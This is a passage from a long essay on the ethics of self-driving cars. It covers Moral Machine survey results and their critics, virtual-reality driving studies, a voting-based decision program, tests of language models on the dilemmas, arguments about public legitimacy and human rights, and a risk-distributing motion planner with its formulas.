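In a published reply, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing while the third did not. One could just as accurately describe the third as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and presumably fewer people would then choose it. This objection is fair but explains only part of the result. Bigman and Gray had also asked 843 Americans to choose among three answers that all mentioned killing, the third being a car that decides whom to save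 and whom to kill without considering personal features. Of these respondents, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. But on half of the questions the new wording reduced the share choosing equality by at least 16 percentage points, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from visitors who, after their thirteen decisions, could set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The results from 585,531 visitors confirmed strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for the law-abiding. For sex, fitness and status, the most common setting was equal treatment, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. Each slider started at a position that the website estimated from the visitor's decisions,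 and visitors may have left the sliders near those positions. If so, the result for status is more striking, and the result for age is weaker evidence than it appears.

The results of the two methods differ most on age. The Moral Machine team suggests that people may not yet have a settled view for either method to measure. That seems plausible, since a respondent can feel inclined to save a child and also dislike a rule that ranks lives by age.

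### In the driver's seat

Answering questions about drawings or written scenarios is very different from driving. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had 189 people drive a car in virtual reality. Figures appeared in both lanes ahead, and the driver had to choose which lane to steer into. When there was one adult in one lane and two in the other, only seven of the 189 drove at the two. Seven also drove at the larger group when the choice was between one and six, and twelve did when it was between one and four.

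Drivers also spared younger figures at the expense of older ones. Since children are shorter, the researchers included kneeling adults to check whether height explained this, and drivers still spared the children. In another set of trials, a single adult stood on the pavement and a group stood in the road. Most drivers mounted the pavement to spare the group, although the researchers had expected them to protect the pedestrian there. Drivers were a little more reluctant to do so for two people than for three or more. This is evidence against the view that the public shares Hübner and White's concern for people outside the danger, at least when a driver has a few seconds to decide.

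In the last trials, drivers chose between hitting a group of two to seven people and going over a cliff. About half went over the cliff regardless of the group's size, and overall, drivers switched to sacrificing themselves between four and five people. Nobody was in real danger, and some participants said afterwards that they had driven into the group expecting only injuries because the car seemed too slow to kill anyone.

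*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of the format directly. Two experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, compared realistic scenes with text, headsets with ordinary screens, and response times of about four seconds with those of just over one second. In every format, participants saved children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and women about 60%. Realistic scenes made participants in the second experiment somewhat more likely to save the elderly, but the format generally mattered much less than the victims' age. The participants were young (average ages 23 and 21), so the experiments cannot show whether older people would be equally consistent.

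All of these formats still made people choose between two victims. The answers respondents can give therefore seem to matter more than what they see, as the following comparison shows.

| Preference | Two options, Moral Machine | Equal treatment offered | Sliders | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | Strong | Survives | Strong | Strong |
| Young over old | Strong | Most choose equality | Strong | Strong |
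| Law-abiding over law-breaking | Moderate | Depends on wording | Strong | Not tested |
| Women over men | Weak | Nearly all choose equality | Equality most common | Moderate |
| High status over low | Present | Most choose equality | Equality most common | Not tested |

People also preferred sparing humans over animals when tested with dilemmas, sliders or virtual reality, but Bigman and Gray did not ask about this preference.

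### Adding probabilities and ordinary traffic

Autonomous vehicles plan their paths by comparing chances of harm, and people's moral judgements change when surveys include those chances. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants programmed their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how much risk of injury they perceived. Someone who would accept the driver's certain death to save five people may not want the car to swerve whenever five people face a slight danger. A survey that includes only certain deaths cannot show how much risk to the pedestrians that person would require before wanting the car to swerve.

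People also favour the simplest manoeuvre more when outcomes are uncertain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites an earlier study in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best overall result. In the Moral Machine, the preference for staying on course was one of the weakest. The two findings are compatible, because staying in lane is more attractive when braking may save everyone, and the cars in the Moral Machine could not brake.

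In ordinary traffic, people want cars to do more than avoid collisions. For *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl showed a representative sample of Germans interactive diagrams of everyday situations and asked how the car should drive. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This is more generous than the 2015 survey answers about buying a car would suggest. One likely reason is that the sacrifice is smaller, since giving a cyclist more room puts a passenger at a small risk instead of killing them.

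Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied traffic situations that, unlike the trolley case, threatened nobody's life. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. In one study, 457 professional ethicists judged the situations, about half from written descriptions and the others from video clips. A second study tested lay people with more immersive scenes. The driver's character strongly and consistently influenced moral judgements in both studies, while the effects of rule-breaking and collisions were less reliable. Changing from text to video altered the size of these effects, though not in a uniform direction.

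The ethicists tended to agree about the cases even when they favoured different moral theories. That is encouraging for everyday driving, but moral theories differ less over minor collisions than over deaths. The finding about character is hard to apply to a machine. People may forgive a driver who speeds because a passenger is badly hurt and condemn one who speeds while drunk, but software has no such motives. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's goals and driving style could play a similar role, so that people would judge a car that brakes late and cuts in as they judge an aggressive driver.

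### From answers to a voting system

Some researchers have tried to turn survey answers into a program that a car could run. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine website. They intended the program only for emergencies in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

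The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers. These record how many of each of twenty kinds of character would die, how many would die in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. For each respondent, the program then looks for 23 weights that turn an outcome into a score:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight 23 × feature 23)

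People are not perfectly consistent, so the model allows for some random variation in their preferences. The probability that a respondent chooses outcome X over outcome Z is

P(X over Z) = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If X scores one point more, it is 84%, and with a lead of 3.5 points it is almost 100%. The program selects the weights that make the respondent's actual choices most probable.

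The program averages the weights from all 1.3 million models in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to run each one. When a new dilemma arises, the car uses the average weights to score each available outcome and selects the one with the highest score.

The average weights, together with the random variation, describe a population of imaginary voters who rank the options in slightly different ways. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the highest-scoring option would win or tie for first in an election among these voters under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so designers need not agree on one, and the car can choose the highest-scoring option without simulating an election. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in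 Automated Systems* (2022) extends this work to other definitions of when one option beats another, such as when a majority prefers it, and arrives at the same choice. It leaves to future work how to stop people from answering strategically to manipulate the result.

But the imaginary voters are all variations on the average respondent, and averaging can change which option wins. In an invented example, a car must kill either one passenger or two pedestrians. There are three respondents and only two weights, and higher scores are better.

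| | Weight per death | Extra weight if a passenger dies | Score for killing the passenger | Score for killing the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −7.0 |
| Second respondent | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Third respondent | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

The second and third respondents would each choose to kill the pedestrians 84% of the time, while the first would almost always choose to kill the passenger. If all three voted repeatedly, killing the pedestrians would get about 56% of the votes. Averaging their weights nevertheless leads to killing the passenger, because the first respondent's preference is so much stronger than the others'.

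To find out how often this happens with real data, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated elections among the individual models and compared the winners with the average model's choices. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two matched 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but the test did not measure how often the program would agree with the actual respondents, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma.

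The individual models are probably rough, because each estimates 23 weights from only about fourteen choices. In a test on artificial voters with only ten weights each, the method identified the right winner 84.3% of the time with thirty choices per voter and 92.4% with a hundred. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. Random error should cancel out, but an error common to all respondents will not. Every choice came from a dilemma without an equal-treatment option, so the program has separate weights for men and women and for people of different social status. The more accurately it reproduces those choices, the more it will act on distinctions that most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore.

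### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of such models, most of them on 10,000 dilemmas. He calculated the same nine effects for each model as Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, and then measured how far the two sets were apart:

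D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human effects. Larger models were closer to the human average. The distance was proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, although nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

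Takemoto's distance measures how closely a model resembles the average visitor to one website, though Takemoto treats a smaller distance as better moral judgement. A model that matched the human effects exactly but ignored age would have a distance of 0.49, and would count as less well aligned for giving the answer that about 80% of people chose when Bigman and Gray offered it. Takemoto acknowledges that the human average comes mostly from Western participants and is not a universal moral standard, and that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance means better judgement in practice. Takemoto also argues that models are unlikely to have memorised the individual dilemmas, since there are so many possible combinations. But a large model could have learned from published accounts of the experiment that people favour the young and the many, which could explain part of the trend.

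A single sentence of instruction can also change a model's distance from the average. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a man, a very religious person or someone with a PhD. They used the same distance formula to compare the answers within each of seven pairs of contrasting personas. Among real visitors to the website, conservatives and progressives gave similar answers, and the largest differences were between age groups and between the sexes. For all three models, political personas made an especially large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered quite consistently under most personas, but its conservative and progressive versions were 0.48 apart.

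The models seem to have acted out stereotypes. GPT-4o favoured people of high status when answering as a conservative and people of low status when answering as a progressive, whereas real progressives on the website favoured high status on average. GPT-4o's answers were a distance of 0.85 from the human average with no persona, and 1.16 from those of real progressives when it answered as a progressive. The other two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were further from the human average without a persona and changed more under most personas. All three models are old, and newer ones may change less. The result still shows that one distance score cannot describe how a model will answer under different instructions.

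Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, returned to the question of which car people would buy. They tested GPT-4o and two versions of it that they had trained further on examples from economic games, one to maximise its own payoff and the other to balance its payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both trained versions gave answers that favoured cars that save more lives. The self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car when family members would be at risk, much like those of the respondents in 2015, while the other version's answers showed equal willingness whoever was on board. The original GPT-4o's answers put other people's lives before its own even when the personal stakes were high. These answers reflect the model's training, since a language model has no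 family and never rides in a car, and a small set of examples was enough to change them.

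## Whether public judgement can justify a rule

Visitors to the Moral Machine saved the younger group about three times in four. A carmaker that wanted to program this preference into its cars could draw four conclusions from the result, each of which needs a premise that the survey does not supply: that people hold this view, that they would accept a car that acted on it, that a rule based on it is legitimate because the public chose it, or that the rule is right.

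| Conclusion | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| People hold this view | They would answer the same way if asked differently, and people who did not take part would agree |
| People would accept the rule | They would react to a real rule, with real victims, as they did to the survey |
| The rule is legitimate because the public chose it | The survey was a fair procedure with authority over everyone, including those who lose by it |
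| The rule is right | Whatever the public prefers is right, or its preferences are good evidence of what is right |

These conclusions do not follow from one another. For example, a parliament can legitimately pass an unpopular law, and people can accept a bad rule because the taxis that follow it are cheap.

### What the experimenters wanted the answers for

The researchers who ran the Moral Machine have mostly been interested in whether the public will accept a rule. They think that policy experts, rather than a referendum, should decide how cars distribute harm, and that experts will do this better if they know what citizens want. Experts who depart from the public's view will then know where to expect resistance and what they have to explain, and experts who disagree among themselves may use the public's preference to break the tie. The researchers also answer the complaint that people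 at a computer do not choose as drivers would. A driver in a crash acts on impulse, but a programmer has time to think, so a car can do what people judge best on reflection.

*The Moral Psychology of AI*, a book chapter, also argues that acceptance matters because people can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they dislike, and even the best rule will save nobody if it keeps people out of the cars that follow it. This is a good reason to find out what passengers will tolerate, but pedestrians and cyclists cannot opt out of other people's cars, and a rule designed to keep customers will tend to favour those customers. Trolley cases may also predict acceptance badly, since respondents in 2015 approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others but did not want to buy one.

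Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the team, has written that they included social status in the experiment partly to make clear that nobody should blindly follow the results (cited in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*). If the data are only information for experts, many objections to the experiment do not apply. However, three of the researchers also helped design the voting program, which would have a car act directly on the average preference. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that this turns a description of opinion into a standard for how machines should behave.

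### Votes and moral knowledge

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine "useless". Majorities can be wrong, and he compares the project to trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also denies that quick clicks on a website express public morality, which develops slowly through history, art, literature and personal experience.

Paulo and colleagues reply that majorities do not guarantee moral truth, but neither do moral philosophers, whose judgements about cases also change with the order and wording of the cases. This is a good answer to anyone who would replace the public with experts, but it does not show that the public's preferences are evidence of what is right, because the philosophers' unreliability does not make the public reliable. They add that public preferences may matter more directly if relativism is true and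 moral truth depends on the beliefs and practices of a group. A relativist would still have to show that a visitor's clicks reflect those beliefs and practices.

In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne (2020) warns against using the experiment to decide what cars should do. Visitors gave first reactions instead of reasoning about the cases, and Etienne argues that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge" (quoted in Rigley, 2022).

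A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 seems to count against this, because it shows that a majority can be more accurate than any single voter. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 52% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, and with more voters its chance approaches certainty. But if each voter has only a 48% chance, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, which may not hold for visitors to the Moral Machine, since they all faced the same kind of forced choice. A defender would need separate evidence that people judge such cases better than chance, which is the point in dispute. Even if the majority were reliable, its verdict would not be a reason that anyone could give to a victim's family.

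LaCroix objects to using moral dilemmas as benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a measure of how well a program does on them. Researchers can score a program that labels photographs because they know what the photographs show, but nobody has a set of correct answers for trolley cases. Philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution, and learn from them by comparing cases. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a man in front of it, so philosophers look for a difference between the cases that explains these intuitions. Any principle they find is only a possible explanation, and only for people who share the intuitions. A program's score against survey answers therefore measures only how well it agrees with the respondents, and LaCroix fears that companies could come to call a car ethical because it scores well.

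Someone who thinks there are no moral facts apart from people's attitudes may reply that agreement with people is the only thing to measure. LaCroix accepts this, but wants researchers to say they are measuring opinion. The claim that moral dilemmas never have a right answer is harder to accept, because a hard case can have one and some of the Moral Machine's cases are easy. On nearly every moral theory, a car that ran over a person to spare a cat would be defective. A benchmark of easy cases could detect faults like that, but it would not help with the contested cases, where a designer is most likely to turn to the public.

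### One answer for every car

Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the experiment is built on the wrong question, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A visitor decides what should happen in one crash, but a rule would govern every car, and people would adjust their lives to it. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park under a rule that spares children rather than old people. Children could run about safely, but cars swerving to avoid them would make it too dangerous for old people to go shopping. If cars mounted the pavement to spare people in the road, it would make sense for everyone to walk in the road. A rule against swerving for people who cross unlawfully would in effect impose the death penalty for jaywalking. Thinking about policies also raises options that a dilemma leaves out, such as guardrails, better-placed crossings and clearer sightlines.

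The car park example is exaggerated, since cars there usually move slowly enough to stop, but the argument also applies to ordinary driving. A planner that gave less weight to risks to old people would pass them a little closer and a little faster every day, and no single encounter would reveal the pattern. The objection is to trolley surveys rather than to consulting the public, since researchers could ask people about policies instead of single crashes. Jaques is looking for a way to turn such questions into a game.

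Answers to trolley problems also don't show how much worse respondents think one harm is than another. Suppose two respondents both want a car to spare a child rather than an adult, but one thinks the child's death is 1.1 times as bad as the adult's and the other thinks it is ten times as bad. They will agree about every case in which one child or one adult is certain to die. But if the car has to choose between a path with a 5% chance of killing the child and a path with a 20% chance of killing the adult, and both respondents weight each harm by its probability, the first will choose the path that endangers the child and the second will choose the other.

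| | Path near the child | Path near the adult | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | Near the child |
| Second respondent | 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | Near the adult |

A ranking of whom to save cannot settle this choice. The voting program also calculates weights, but it infers them from how consistently people choose between deaths that are certain to happen, not from how much risk they would accept.

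Dilemmas with groups of different sizes reveal more, because a person who saves one child instead of four adults seems to count the child's death as more than four times as bad as an adult's. That inference assumes that harms to different people add up, which a supporter of maximin would deny. Applying the result to risks also assumes that a 20% chance of death is one fifth as bad as death. In an example from the Moral Machine team, ordinary cars would kill 100 people and either of two programs would kill only 20. One program would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, and the other would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. The team says that answers to trolley cases do not settle which program is better, but give researchers somewhere to start.

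### Preferences that conflict with rights

Some preferences should not become rules however many people share them. The Moral Machine did not cover ethnicity, religion or nationality. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that smaller studies using trolley cases found that people favoured their compatriots and in some cases discriminated by race, class or disability. If a majority wanted cars to spare its own ethnic group, that would give lawmakers no reason to require it.

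Human rights law provides a more formal version of this objection. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and forbids discrimination in how people enjoy the rights it contains. Together, these provisions seem to rule out a law requiring cars always to sacrifice one kind of person to save another. Another argument is that people in a dilemma have an even chance of survival until a program takes it away from some of them. This argument is weaker, because a car that simply brakes in its lane hits whoever is in front of it, so it doesn't give people an even chance either.

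Survey evidence may not help a carmaker in court either. Courts judge negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have done. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court said that testimony from actual reasonable people about how they would have acted is irrelevant, because the standard is a legal one for the court to apply.

Harris appeals to an 1884 case in which two shipwrecked sailors faced a murder charge for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they had acted to save their own lives. Harris concludes that nobody may assume that necessity permits a car to kill innocent road users. Paulo and colleagues reply that democracies can change their laws, and that a preference is not immoral just because the law forbids acting on it. The sailors were also individuals in a sudden emergency, while a legislature would make general rules for situations that it expects to recur. On this view, a majority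 preference may become law unless it violates constitutional rights. That is a fair account of how democracies make law, but it concedes an important point to Harris, because rights then exclude some preferences no matter how many people hold them.

### Starting from the public's judgements

Reflective equilibrium, which goes back to a 1951 paper by John Rawls, is a way of using judgements about cases without treating them as final. A person adjusts their general principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. Someone who wants to minimise deaths but recoils from the survival lottery must revise the principle or overcome the reaction. The person doing this is usually a philosopher working from their own judgements, but Savulescu and colleagues propose starting from the public's.

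They argue that anyone who ignores the public still relies on intuitions. Moral theories conflict, and philosophers support them partly with intuitions about cases, so a policy based on theory alone would depend on the intuitions of a few unusual people. They also argue that in a democracy, public support for a policy is a reason to adopt it, though other reasons can outweigh it.

In their procedure, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, researchers first set aside answers that change with irrelevant details such as the wording or order of the questions or the respondent's mood. They check that respondents represent the population and had time to think, and where possible they compare what people say with what they do. Policymakers then test the remaining judgements against the moral theories that philosophers take seriously, with advice from ethicists, lawyers and, where feasible,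 citizens' juries. A preference gains support from each theory that agrees with it, and policymakers drop any preference that most theories reject, however popular it is. Unlike Rawls's method, this one does not revise the theories, because its aim is a policy that people with different theories can accept.

The preference for saving more people does well under this procedure. Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, discusses a rescue boat that can reach either one sailor or five before a storm drowns the rest. Utilitarians, who want to produce the most well-being, would save the five. So would people who did not know which sailor they were, because their chance of living would be five in six, rather than one in two if the captain tossed a coin. In a survey, 107 of 109 people also chose to save the five. The preference still holds when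 people have another option. When all three of the answers Bigman and Gray offered mentioned killing, 81.6% wanted to save more people. Their published table shows the opposite, which led Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, to question the finding, but Bigman has confirmed to Paulo and colleagues that the table's figures are reversed. A strict egalitarian would still toss the coin, but could no longer object that the rule rests only on a vote.

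Other preferences expose weaknesses in the procedure. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's results as robust, partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same answers. But adding a third option changed most of the answers in Bigman and Gray's surveys, so much of the data should have failed the screening. The second stage depends on which theories are included and how they are counted, since two versions of utilitarianism could count as one theory or two. Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject, which is when policymakers most need one.

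### Why the public should have a say

In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the people should decide whom these cars will save, after a broad public debate. They do not claim that a majority makes a rule right. They argue that moral theory is supposed to guide action, so the people who have to act on it must be able to understand it. Philosophers can help by drafting principles, working out their implications and criticising the arguments on each side. The debate may be needed even where a government has consulted experts. Bonnefon has complained that Germany's ethics commission gave citizens no chance to state their preferences, although its specialists disagreed.

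This is a strong argument for giving the public a role, but a survey is not enough. People who lose a vote in parliament after an open debate have had a chance to persuade the others, and can try again at the next election. Visitors to the Moral Machine had not agreed to be bound by the result, and most of the people it would affect never took part. A referendum would solve that problem, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, who compared referendums with the collective method in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, concluded that referendums often give crude results that miss the reasons behind people's preferences.

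Majorities can also vote for their own safety. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a population that is 70% elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly. They would not let such a vote settle the matter, because the majority directed it against an identifiable minority. This is one reason Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights to the collective method, as a tie-breaker when public preferences and moral theories do not give a clear answer. They argue that human rights have a better claim to this role than any single theory, because these rights express an international agreement reached through long and difficult social processes.

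Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, finds the addition valuable but doubts that it is an independent source of justification. Moral theories that forbid discrimination are applied before the tie-breaker, so appealing to rights may count the same consideration twice. Rights may also exclude some rules without determining which of the remaining rules to choose. The first doubt matters less for whether a rule is legitimate than for whether it is morally right, because a right that a country has accepted in a treaty binds its legislators even if it adds no new moral reason.

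### What it would take to spare the young

The preference for sparing the young is a good test of these replies because it was among the strongest in the Moral Machine and is much less clearly a prejudice than a preference for the rich. The first step in justifying it as a rule would be to show that people hold it, and the current evidence does not show this. When all three of Bigman and Gray's answers mentioned killing, 38.8% of people wanted to save the young and 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age. This result is hard to interpret because ignoring age could mean staying in lane whoever is there, or choosing at random. A better survey would specify what the car does in each case and would include injuries and probabilities as well as certain deaths.

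A better survey might still support a rule that favours the young. Savulescu reports that when people allocated scarce medical treatment, they strongly preferred to save younger patients, even if all the patients would live for the same number of years afterwards. But a doctor who gives a ventilator to one patient does not endanger the other, who is already ill. Steering a car towards an old person is harder to justify if, like Foot, we distinguish between injuring people and failing to help them.

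Evidence that people accept a rule would have to include those whom the rule disadvantages. The Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, but reweighting the American answers made little difference, so self-interest is probably not the main reason visitors preferred to spare the young. Still, nobody has shown that old people would tolerate cars programmed to give their safety less weight, and they could not avoid such cars by refusing to ride in them.

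A rule would be legitimate only if a legislature adopted it openly and within the limits of human rights. Paulo and Kirchmair note that most jurisdictions ban age discrimination, and Germany already forbids driverless cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics. Where such bans apply, survey results could at most prompt a campaign to change the law.

Whether the rule would be right is less settled than these bans suggest. Suppose a car must hit either a 20-year-old with 60 years left to live or a 60-year-old with 20 years left. Someone who is equally likely to be either can expect 30 more years if the car spares the younger person, 10 if it spares the older one and 20 if it chooses at random, which favours sparing the younger person. Utilitarians would usually make the same choice. A follower of Kant would object that human dignity requires the car to treat both alike. Harris has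 defended a "fair innings" view of medical resources, which gives everyone an equal claim to be saved until about 70 and so gives a 20-year-old no priority over a 60-year-old. For Harris, a life has value because the person living it values it, and an older person may value theirs just as much. Savulescu favours priority for the young but says he has no definitive argument for it.

The theories that support sparing the young imply different rules. A rule based on remaining years would favour a healthy pensioner over a dying child. It would also slightly favour women over men of the same age, because women live longer on average. Almost all of Bigman and Gray's respondents rejected that preference when they could choose to treat men and women equally. A rule based on how much life people have already had would favour a 35-year-old over a 50-year-old even if both had 20 years left.

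Defenders of a rule that spares the young can point out that age differs from sex or race because most people are young first and old later. Each person would benefit from the rule when young and be disadvantaged by it when old. But people who are already old when the rule begins would be disadvantaged without having benefited, since driverless cars did not exist when they were young. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that it is morally unclear whether age should count, and that the human right to equality settles the question in favour of ignoring it.

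A legislature that disagreed would still have to tell engineers how much extra danger an old person may face to make a child safer, and at what age a person counts as old. The car would also have to recognise who is old. Hölzer says current systems cannot do this reliably, and that their sensors have more trouble detecting children because they are smaller. A car could therefore expose children to more danger than adults even if its planner gave everyone's risk the same weight.

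## An algorithm that spreads risk among road users

A planner can divide risk among people without knowing their ages. It needs only a risk figure for each person and a formula for comparing different divisions of risk. Geisslinger and colleagues published the most developed planner of this kind in a journal in 2023. Anyone can download the software, and its harm estimates ignore age, sex and every other personal characteristic. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains the formulas more fully and reports further tests.

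### A risk figure for each person

The planner starts from a reference path, such as the middle of the lane. It samples end points at various distances to either side and with various arrival speeds, then draws a smooth curve from the car's current position to each one. Each candidate path covers two seconds of driving, and the planner repeats the process every tenth of a second. Geisslinger tried longer paths, but they took more computing time without improving the driving much.

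A neural network then predicts where every other road user will be at each moment. Its prediction is a bell-shaped distribution spread over the ground, highest at the most likely position. The probability of a collision at that moment is roughly the share of the distribution that falls inside the area the car would occupy:

p = ∬ f(x, y) dx dy

Here f is the density of the distribution at each point, and the integral covers the car's area.

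To estimate harm, the planner first works out how abruptly the collision would change each party's velocity. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is

Δv = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 18 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The square root comes to 32 km/h. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h, because the lighter party takes nearly all of the change.

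A second formula turns this change into a harm figure between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw records, impacts on the driver's side appeared more harmful than impacts on the other side, but only because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so the researchers treated the two sides as equal.

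H is the probability that a collision causes an injury of at least grade 3 ("serious") on a standard medical scale. The planner uses this probability as its measure of how bad the collision would be. All injuries of grade 3 or higher count the same, whether a badly broken thigh or a death. This was partly deliberate, since Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Defining H as a probability also makes the risk figure, p × H, easy to interpret as the estimated chance that this person will be in a collision that causes serious injury.

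A path has many such figures for each person, one for every moment, and the planner keeps only the highest:

R = max over time of p × H

The algorithm cannot add up the risks from successive moments, because a pedestrian who is in the way now will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later, and the sum would count one collision many times.

The estimates allow for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for the chance that the sensors have missed someone or got their position wrong. The predicted distributions can also include places where no vehicle could drive, which makes the calculated probabilities on the road itself too low. In Geisslinger's prototype, the ethical additions more than doubled the computing time for each path. Nearly all of the increase came from estimating risk, and only about a thousandth came from the formula that compares people's risks.

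### Checks that come before the costs

The planner sorts its candidate paths into four levels. The lowest level contains paths that the car could not physically follow. The second contains paths with a predicted collision, and the third contains paths that avoid a predicted collision but exceed a maximum acceptable risk, written R_max. The top level contains valid paths, which pass every check. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains at least one path, so it exceeds R_max only when no path is valid.

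The level also determines what the planner counts. With J standing for cost, a valid path has the cost

J_total = J_risk + J_mobility + J_comfort

If no path is valid, the planner drops the last two terms and compares the paths by risk alone. A delay can therefore count against a safe path in ordinary driving, but not in an emergency.

Geisslinger tested the threshold with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. The car overtook when there was no threshold but stayed behind the scooter when R_max was set at one in ten million, even though it had no rule about overtaking or safe distances. The result depends on how far ahead the car plans, since with paths of only one second it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking.

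Neither Foot's nor Thomson's way of protecting bystanders had a threshold below which a small risk is acceptable. This planner allows for such a threshold but does not set its value. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value to public debate. They suggest the present safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine.

In *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), Sarah Thornton, Christian Gerdes and colleagues had instead treated some duties as hard constraints, which a path must satisfy, and others as costs, which a path may incur if it does well enough in other respects. A constraint prevents many small benefits to others from outweighing one person's interests, but the engineer must decide what happens when no path satisfies it. R_max is a compromise between the two. It works as a constraint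 as long as some path can meet it, and when none can, the algorithm chooses a path based on the costs.

### Four terms in one formula

The risk cost combines four principles. For n people with risks R₁ to Rₙ, the terms are:

total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

equality: J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people

maximin: J_M = (the highest H)^γ

responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

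The planner adds them with weights:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The first term is the rule of minimising expected harm. The equality term rises when some people face much more danger than others. The maximin term depends only on the worst harm that anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely the collision is. On its own it would forbid driving past a cyclist, but the other terms can outweigh it. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, makes the maximin term smaller, because harm figures of several tenths would otherwise outweigh risks that are usually tiny fractions.

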